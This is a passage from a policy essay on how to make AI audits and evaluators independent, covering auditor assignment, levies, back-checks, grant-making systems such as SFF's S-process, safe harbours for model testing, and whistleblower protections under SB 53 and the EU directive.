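2. A separately governed fund collects compulsory fees from companies. Its allocation committee picks an IVO, and the company can object to a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications but can't choose a replacement.
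3. Before testing starts, the IVO records its question, its methods and the evidence it needs. If the company refuses to hand over evidence, an arbitrator makes a binding decision.
4. The fund pays the IVO for completed stages of work, whatever it finds.
5. The company and the oversight body receive the full report, while the public gets a statement of the scope, result and limitations.

Illinois would give the public more than this by requiring a redacted copy of the report itself. The proposal also barely addresses whether an IVO could itself publish a finding that the oversight body ignored.

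Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to examine everyday uses of AI, such as a tutor in a school, whereas most of the American laws and bills concentrate on catastrophes. Rumman Chowdhury's Humane Intelligence, one of the groups behind the paper, could benefit from demand for that work, much as METR could benefit from demand for audits of frontier developers. But the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, because a model that is safe to release may still assess job applicants poorly, and an audit of its developer wouldn't reveal that.

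### Insufficient evidence as a finding

If an auditor can only pass or fail a company, the company may do better by withholding evidence than by sharing it. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding evidence. The audit report would have to state what the auditor could not assess and why.

Suppose auditors assess 100 companies, of which 20 have a serious flaw that internal records would reveal. Fifteen of those 20 withhold the records, and so do 8 of the 80 sound companies, which want to protect trade secrets. If auditors pass every company in which they can't prove a flaw, 95 companies pass, and 15 of them (16%) are flawed. If auditors can instead report insufficient evidence when a company withholds its records, 72 companies pass, all of them sound, and 5 fail. Auditors report insufficient evidence for the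 other 23, of which 15 (65%) are flawed.

The eight sound companies now look suspicious, which gives them a reason to agree on a secure way to share their records. But an auditor might use the third finding, "insufficient evidence", to avoid a difficult judgement, because it is hard to prove wrong. Kalkar and colleagues therefore require good support for it, and a public record of what the auditor requested and the company refused would provide much of that support. Regulators would also have to attach a consequence to the finding. If a company can release its model after three "insufficient evidence" findings in a row, it has little reason to share its records.

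Official auditors also have trouble getting complete information. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside firm for data about its algorithm. The agency failed to give the state's auditor complete and timely data, which impeded later audits. The Illinois Act requires auditors to describe the information they reviewed, but doesn't specify what they should conclude when a company withholds something important.

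### Five devices compared

Rule-makers can combine five devices to make auditors more independent of the companies they examine. Kalkar and colleagues' proposal uses all of them in some form, while the laws use very few:

| Device | What it addresses | What can still go wrong | Use in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Whoever assigns auditors may have favourites | None of the laws |
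| Payment from a pooled levy | Fear of losing a client's fees | The company may still choose the auditor | None for audits; Illinois levies fees for the state's own costs |
| Rotation | Growing too close to one client | The company may pick a lenient successor, and the new auditor has to learn the company's systems | None of the laws |
| Bans on other business | Going easy on a client that also buys advice | A sister company may sell the advice instead | Illinois bars financial interests, which may or may not cover consulting |
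| Back-checks | Careless or false reports | The checker may share the auditor's assumptions | None of the laws; California will have procedures for withdrawing IVO status |

A levy is the device with the most precedents, but several of them are weaker than they look. Kalkar and colleagues point to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American financial auditors and is funded by compulsory fees from companies, but those companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Drug companies' fees likewise pay for review by the Food and Drug Administration, a public agency. In Illinois, developers will similarly pay towards the cost of running the state's regime, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

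British financial regulation offers a closer precedent for letting a regulator assign evaluators. The Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a firm at the firm's expense, and can appoint the reviewer itself. AI regulators could begin with this power, because it needs no permanent fund and they could save it for cases where an ordinary audit looked unreliable. The Meta Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, is more of a warning, because it still needs further money from Meta to continue, even though Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for it.

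Rotation could even give a company more chances to find a lenient auditor if the company chose each new one. In Gujarat, auditors were limited to three years with the same plant, but false reports were still widespread. Rotation makes more sense where someone other than the company assigns the auditors.

Kalkar and colleagues would forbid an IVO from selling advice or repairs to a company it evaluates, following a similar rule for American financial auditors. Goodfire, for example, both studies OpenAI's models and helps fix them, so it could hardly serve as OpenAI's IVO. A drawback of the ban is that the people who find a fault are often the best placed to repair it.

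Kalkar and colleagues propose a version of the back-check that reviews the quality of audits that are chosen at random, have the highest stakes or attract credible complaints. A protected reserve would pay for other evaluators to repeat tests, and the original evaluator couldn't veto this. Where possible, they would also hide simulated cases among evaluators' ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do, to see how well evaluators perform when they don't know they are being checked.

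Back-checks need a credible penalty. Suppose an auditor would save $1 million by skipping difficult work, and losing its licence would cost it $10 million. If reviewers check 20% of audits and always catch the omission, and the regulator always revokes the licence, the auditor's expected loss from skipping the work is $2 million (0.2 × $10 million), which is more than it saves. But if few others could replace the auditor, the regulator might revoke its licence in only 40% of proven cases. The expected loss would then be $0.8 million, which is less than the auditor saves.

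### Objections and replies

According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors. Kalkar and colleagues agree that the standards and institutions don't exist yet, but they would introduce requirements in stages as methods improve. Illinois has given developers and auditors about 18 months to prepare. Waiting for mature standards could take much longer, since few organisations will invest in becoming auditors before anyone has to hire them.

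Whether there are enough auditors depends on how much they have to examine. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI covers four claims and will take around 500 working days. If ten developers each needed a yearly audit of that size, the work would occupy about 23 people full time (10 × 500 / 220), or 45 for audits every six months. METR alone has nearly 50 staff. But if examining a whole company took ten times as long, yearly audits would need about 230 people and six-monthly ones about 450. An early law could reasonably require deep audits of a few questions, which would do more good than shallow audits of everything.

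Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. An audit of 500 working days at $2,000 a day would cost $1 million, or at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the Illinois duty covers. An audit ten times as large would cost $10 million, and a company could save money by skipping it and paying the maximum penalty. A penalty tied to revenue would remove that incentive.

Developers can also object that audits endanger their secrets. The Illinois Act addresses most of this concern by letting them keep documents on their premises and redact trade secrets. Kalkar and colleagues propose adding security checks on evaluators, who could lose their status for mishandling information, and letting an arbitrator decide whether a company must share a disputed document. This would protect secrets without leaving the final decision to the company, though the arbitrator would need enough technical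 knowledge to distinguish valuable secrets from information that is merely embarrassing.

The hardest objection to answer is that the industry or politicians may capture the regulators. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. A careful developer might want a rule that also binds its rivals, so their support doesn't show that the law is weak. But the law leaves them the choices that matter most to them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has also circulated a federal bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. In California, engineers from AI companies must sit alongside AI safety experts on the working groups that help set the criteria for IVOs.

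Political capture is just as plausible. The FRONTIER AI Act would have the Commerce Department license evaluators, and officials have already stopped that department's AI centre from publishing its assessments. Brundage and colleagues instead propose that a nonprofit oversee auditors, with the government approving its standards. Kalkar and colleagues would divide the work so that no single body writes the rules, applies them and judges its own performance. This would make it harder to capture the whole system at once. But the new bodies would probably recruit from the same small circle of specialists, whose shared views Kalkar and colleagues describe as a possible "monoculture".

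Accreditation could make the field less diverse. If an accreditor approves only established methods, evaluators who think those methods are wrong can't get a licence, and developers can justify turning them away. California reduces this danger a little by letting applicants propose their own methods, though the agency still judges those methods. Kalkar and colleagues want a method's status to depend on evidence of what it can measure. This would help dissenters who have good data, but those with a promising, untested idea would still need money and access to a model to produce that evidence.

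## Arrangements that keep dissenting research funded and protected

A dissenting researcher with an untested idea needs money, a model to test it on and some protection against losing a job or a model account over the result. Audit laws provide none of these. People have tried more new arrangements for funding than for the other two, because donors can change how they give without anyone's permission. Access and legal protection depend mostly on developers and legislatures.

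### The S-process

SFF distributes Jaan Tallinn's money through the S-process, short for "simulation process". According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), it generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund, whether or not the others agree. It has six steps:

1. Applicants ask for a speculation grant, a quick payment that trusted people called speculators can approve. In past rounds, over 95% of the applications that went on to a full evaluation had received one.
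2. Several recommenders study the applications. For each one, a recommender states how valuable an extra dollar would be at every level of funding.
3. The recommenders discuss their views and revise their numbers.
4. Tallinn states how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar.
5. An algorithm gives the recommenders turns. On each turn, a recommender's next slice of money goes to the project that he or she values most, given what every project already has.
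6. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

For example, suppose recommenders A, B and C each have $200,000 and allocate it in slices of $100,000. They value an extra dollar as follows:

| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing lab, first $200,000 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8.0 |
| Testing lab, next $200,000 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Training programme, up to $200,000 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Critic's study, up to $200,000 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2.7 |

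On the first turn, A and B each give $100,000 to the lab, and C gives $100,000 to the critic. The lab now has $200,000, so on the second turn A and B prefer to fund the training programme, while C gives the critic another $100,000. Each project ends up with $200,000. A committee that allocated the money by average score would have given the lab $400,000, the training programme $200,000 and the critic nothing.

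Under the S-process, the other recommenders, A and B, can't block an unpopular project like this study, but the donor can. If Tallinn divided C's money between A and B, the critic would again get nothing.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants that only some recommenders supported. Twelve recommenders worked in three groups: a Main Track, a Freedom Track concerned with concentrations of authority, and a Fairness Track concerned with people who lack power. AI Safety Camp's $200,000 came entirely from the Freedom Track, and 33 of the 88 projects listed received money from only one track. Some recommenders may have given a project nothing only because they hadn't studied it or expected someone else to fund it. The clearest case of disagreement is Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company that received $667,000 even though two recommenders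 publicly disowned the grant (marked by two asterisks in the list).

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt frontier AI development, received $1.61 million, 97% of it from the Freedom Track. That split may partly reflect conflict-of-interest rules, because the institute's president, Nate Soares, was a recommender on the Main Track.

Researchers who put present harms first received less money. The three Fairness Track recommenders directed $1.8 million, or 5% of the total, while the three on the Freedom Track directed $14 million. SFF had estimated $2 to $4 million for each track. Tallinn may have trusted the Fairness recommenders less, or they may have found fewer projects they liked. Inviting people with other priorities to recommend grants doesn't guarantee that those priorities will get much funding.

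### Too many applications

The S-process depends on recommenders having time to notice an unusual project. Zach, a 2026 recommender, complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the work took far more than the promised 30 hours and that he probably read no application in full. The round had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, so 30 hours would allow about nine minutes for each. Such a short reading probably hurts unfamiliar ideas most, because recommenders already know what well-known labs do.

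SFF's side replied that recommenders had to skim all the proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that they divided the in-depth evaluations among themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, still thinks well of the process but agrees in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that it was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications.

Zach also found that some recommenders had entered numbers that didn't match their views. One experienced recommender's figures implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, until Zach objected. An algorithm can't correct for this, and if only one recommender likes a project, nobody else's numbers can make up for the mistake.

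To its credit, SFF let an evaluator say publicly that it was dissatisfied with its own methods, which few foundations would do. But another recommender from the same round commented that SFF had suggested they hold off on writing about their greatest concern until SFF had settled on a policy.

According to *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, rotating recommenders also can't promise an organisation support for next year, or decide that a project should exist and look for someone to run it. SFF's side answers that three to six recommenders usually return each year and that its 30 to 40 speculators provide continuity. But rotation also has an advantage for dissenters, because a recommender who may be gone next year has little power to steer their research.

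### Regranting and shared platforms

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to an individual, who can spend it without a committee's approval. Manifund's regrantors make their decisions in public, sometimes within days. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 worth about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000, which can pay for a few months of one person's work but not for a research group. Making decisions in public lets outsiders criticise a regrantor's choices, but it could also deter a regrantor with a job in the field from backing an awkward project. SFF lets recommenders remain anonymous, as three did in 2025.

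Lightcone Commons applies the S-process to many donors at once. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, explains in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that donors can choose projects themselves, follow the platform's evaluators or bring their own. When two donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if a donor with $10 million wants a project to have up to $100,000 and one with $5 million wants it to have $150,000, they split the first $100,000 two to one and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000. The first gives about $67,000 in total and the second about $83,000.

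No donor or evaluator can veto another's grant. Habryka may decline to handle a particular payment, but the donor can then send it directly. Evaluators can also ignore applications outside their expertise, which should relieve some of the pressure that SFF's recommenders faced.

Evaluators earn 2% of the money that donors direct through them, or $40,000 on $2 million. This rewards evaluators for persuading donors, and an evaluator whose views no donor shares will earn nothing. Habryka personally picks the evaluators unless a donor brings one. Letting donors bring their own evaluators is probably the platform's best protection for dissent, because a donor from outside the field can add a different outlook without building a foundation.

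In multi-donor funds such as AISTOF and the Long-Term Future Fund, donors pool their money and a small staff decides who receives grants. This makes grantees less vulnerable to one donor leaving, but they still have to convince the same few people. Mowshowitz warns that large regranting organisations tend to be cautious and to make correlated mistakes.

### Surviving the loss of a donor

A group can also limit the share of its budget that comes from any one donor. Suppose it spends $2 million a year and has $1 million in reserve. If a donor who provides 90% of its budget leaves, the reserve lasts less than seven months. If the donor provides 40%, the reserve lasts 15 months, which is long enough to look for a replacement.

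A cap on the share of a group's funding that one donor can provide is hardest on the groups that most need protection. With a 40% cap, a group that can raise only $100,000 from everyone else could accept just $67,000 from that donor, even if the donor wanted to give more. SFF's matching pledges create a similar difficulty. They are meant to make grantees more independent by encouraging other donors, but $1.39 million of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1.61 million was conditional on outside donations. SFF tries to help by publishing *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which lists grants it would recommend beyond Tallinn's budget.

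An endowment removes the need for renewals, but it is expensive. At a 4% return after inflation, paying a group $1 million a year forever takes $25 million. Paying it for ten years takes only about $8.1 million, because the group can also spend the capital. Ten-year funding seems better suited to research, since it gives a dissenting group time to show results without supporting it forever if it proves wrong. The donor would have to give the money irrevocably at the start, because a ten-year promise that the donor can cancel works like a series of one-year grants.

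| Arrangement | Who has to approve | Main help to a dissenter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-process | One recommender whom the donor trusts | Other recommenders can't block a grant | The donor decides whose judgement counts |
| Manifund regranting | One regrantor | Quick decisions | Small grants |
| Lightcone Commons | One donor, or an evaluator whom a donor follows | Donors can bring their own evaluators | Evaluators earn more by pleasing donors |
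| Multi-donor fund | The fund's staff | Survives the loss of one donor | One team's blind spots |
| Cap on a donor's share | Several donors | More time to replace a donor | Penalises groups with few supporters |
| Endowment | The donor, once | No renewals | Ties up a lot of money |
| Public grant | Reviewers or officials | Money from outside the field's usual donors | Politicians can make subjects unwelcome |

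### One large funder or several

In July 2026 Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, argued that two funders of Coefficient Giving's present size would be better than one twice as big. He was writing about philanthropy in general, including global health and animal welfare, but used AI safety as an example. He considers funding too concentrated if nobody else could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one left, and he thinks this is true of many of Coefficient's grantees.

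Lewars says he has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. This is anecdotal, but grant records would never show this kind of influence, because the organisation drops the plan before anyone rejects it. He also argues that one funder's blind spots and scandals affect everyone, and that the same institution is unlikely to be good at judging both a $100,000 grant to a new group and a $100 million grant to an established one.

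He thinks the question is urgent because of the expected wealth from AI companies, which he puts at more than $37 billion. Coefficient and the global health funder GiveWell together gave away about $1.4 billion in 2025, and he doubts that a large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year. Even if both doubled their giving every year, they would need about four years to give away $37 billion. If new donors just give their money to the existing institutions, much of it may therefore sit unspent.

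Lewars acknowledges that new foundations would compete for the few experienced grantmakers, make worse decisions at first and duplicate one another's costs, and that two of them might unknowingly fund the same budget. He accepts these as short-term drawbacks of moving to a better system, and suggests expanding medium-sized funders instead of creating new ones. He expects no more than about fifteen large funders, which would limit the unilateralist's curse, and notes that a single funder can also back a harmful project, with no peer to dissuade it.

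His answer to the unilateralist's curse is that a few funders who share their assessments are hardly acting alone. Sharing assessments conflicts with his case for diversity, unless the funders share only warnings about dangerous projects and not ordinary rejections.

Lewars is also too optimistic about staffing, at least for AI safety. He answers the objection that everyone would hire from the same circle by pointing to roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. They could do a lot for a global health fund, but few could judge an interpretability proposal. Universities, the security industry and product safety are more promising places to recruit. Lewars runs an advisory firm for major donors and manages a small fund, and he tells readers to discount his argument because of that interest.

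A new funder staffed from the same circle could still keep grantees operating if another donor went bankrupt, and it could pay for work that Good Ventures declines for reasons other than quality. It would do much less for a researcher whom the whole circle considers mistaken.

Funders could find out how independently they judge by scoring the same applications without seeing one another's scores. Lightcone Commons nearly has this data, but by default its evaluators can see one another's rankings, so agreement might come from copying. SFF may have more useful records, because it keeps recommenders' initial and final numbers and lets each recommender publish their own. Comparing the two sets of numbers would show how much of the original disagreement remained after discussion.

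### Testing a model without permission

Funding is of little use to a researcher if developers deny access to their models. Anyone can open an account and test a released model, but the terms of service often prohibit the most useful tests, such as trying to make the model produce forbidden content to see whether its safeguards work. The developer can close the account of a researcher who does this, which also ends access for every other project that uses the account.

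Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in 2024, which they summarised for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A developer would voluntarily promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws (the legal safe harbour), and not to suspend or slow down their accounts (the technical one). Researchers would have to protect users' privacy, obey the law and avoid harming anyone.

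A promise not to sue isn't enough to protect researchers, because a developer can still close their accounts easily and without going to court. Lawsuits are rarer but can frighten researchers more. American laws on computer misuse and bypassing copy protection are broad enough for a company to use them to threaten a tester, and OpenAI argued in its copyright dispute with The New York Times that the newspaper's probing of its models amounted to hacking.

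The main objection is that malicious users would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would apply only to people who could show afterwards that they had followed the rules. That works for lawsuits, but a developer has to decide about a suspicious account within minutes. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest involving independent third parties, reviewing some researchers in advance and letting others appeal. Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge good faith in their policies on security research, so a critic would be relying on the judgement of the company they had embarrassed.

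Developers have adopted only parts of this. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing protection for security researchers to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed deliberate stress tests but made no explicit legal promise. No large developer seems to have made both promises in full by late 2026. Some have preferred bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for biological misuse required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their findings. Such a programme can help developers fix flaws, but it doesn't help researchers who want to publish what they find.

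A copyright exemption for AI safety testing would probably not have been enough. Researchers requested one, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, largely because it attributed their difficulties to companies' control of their own platforms. Legislators could instead require large developers to offer a safe harbour and an outside appeal. This would cover only released models, so it would complement embedded evaluation rather than replace it.

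Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the developer can't cut off a researcher's access by closing an account. Researchers can also retrain the model or study its internal workings, and a second team can repeat a test on exactly the same version. Dissenters who think a popular evaluation method is unsound can often demonstrate the flaw on an open model. Open models are less useful for testing claims about a particular closed model, and they don't show how a company supervises its own agents. Open weights also let malicious users remove safeguards, so anyone arguing for their release has to consider more than researchers' independence.

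If a high-end processor rents for $3 an hour, running these models on eight of them for two weeks costs about $8,000, which a small grant can cover. Training a large model from scratch costs far more. Britain's AI Research Resource and the American National AI Research Resource pilot offer researchers shared public machines, but the American pilot has relied partly on contributions from companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. California's SB 53 provides for planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but does not guarantee the money to build it. Whoever runs such a machine chooses its users, so dissenters would benefit from rules that allocate some of the time by lottery among competent proposals.

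### What whistleblower laws protect

Some dangers are visible only to employees. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some employees who report them. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress does not seem to have passed it.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill |
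|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers' employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former staff, job applicants, contractors and people working under them | Current and former employees, and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security flaws and serious dangers |
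| Whom they can tell | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues who can investigate | The company's reporting channel or the authorities, and the public under certain conditions | Federal officials, Congress, or people in the company who can act |
| Does telling an outside evaluator count? | No | Only in special cases | Probably not |

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing protected reports or writing contracts that prevent them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on their report. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so an employee worried about a biased hiring tool would have to rely on California's general protection for people who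 report illegal conduct. SB 53 also might not protect an engineer outside the safety team who happened to discover a catastrophic danger.

The EU directive covers more people than SB 53 but, for AI, only breaches of the AI Act, so an employee who reports a dangerous but lawful practice may have no protection. It allows disclosure to the public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. Unlike SB 53, it could also protect a paid evaluator who reports a developer to the authorities, because it covers contractors' staff.

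None of these laws would clearly have protected the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. SB 53 probably covered them as safety researchers, and a warning to an executive about a specific catastrophic danger could have qualified for protection. A message to Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research would not have qualified, because SB 53 doesn't list outside experts among the people an employee may tell. A general argument against a new model design might also not have been specific enough. SB 53 also doesn't protect an employee who criticises a developer in a newspaper.

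Legislators could close the largest gap by adding accredited evaluators to the list of permitted recipients. An evaluator could understand a technical warning faster than most prosecutors and check it against the company's records. Developers would reasonably want evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential, and the evaluators' contracts already require this.

The EU's whistleblower directive lets an outside organisation run a company's reporting channel, so a developer in Europe could voluntarily give that role to METR or Apollo. Employees could then report breaches of the AI Act to that organisation with legal protection. This would be a large change for Apollo, whose current terms at OpenAI restrict its conversations with employees.
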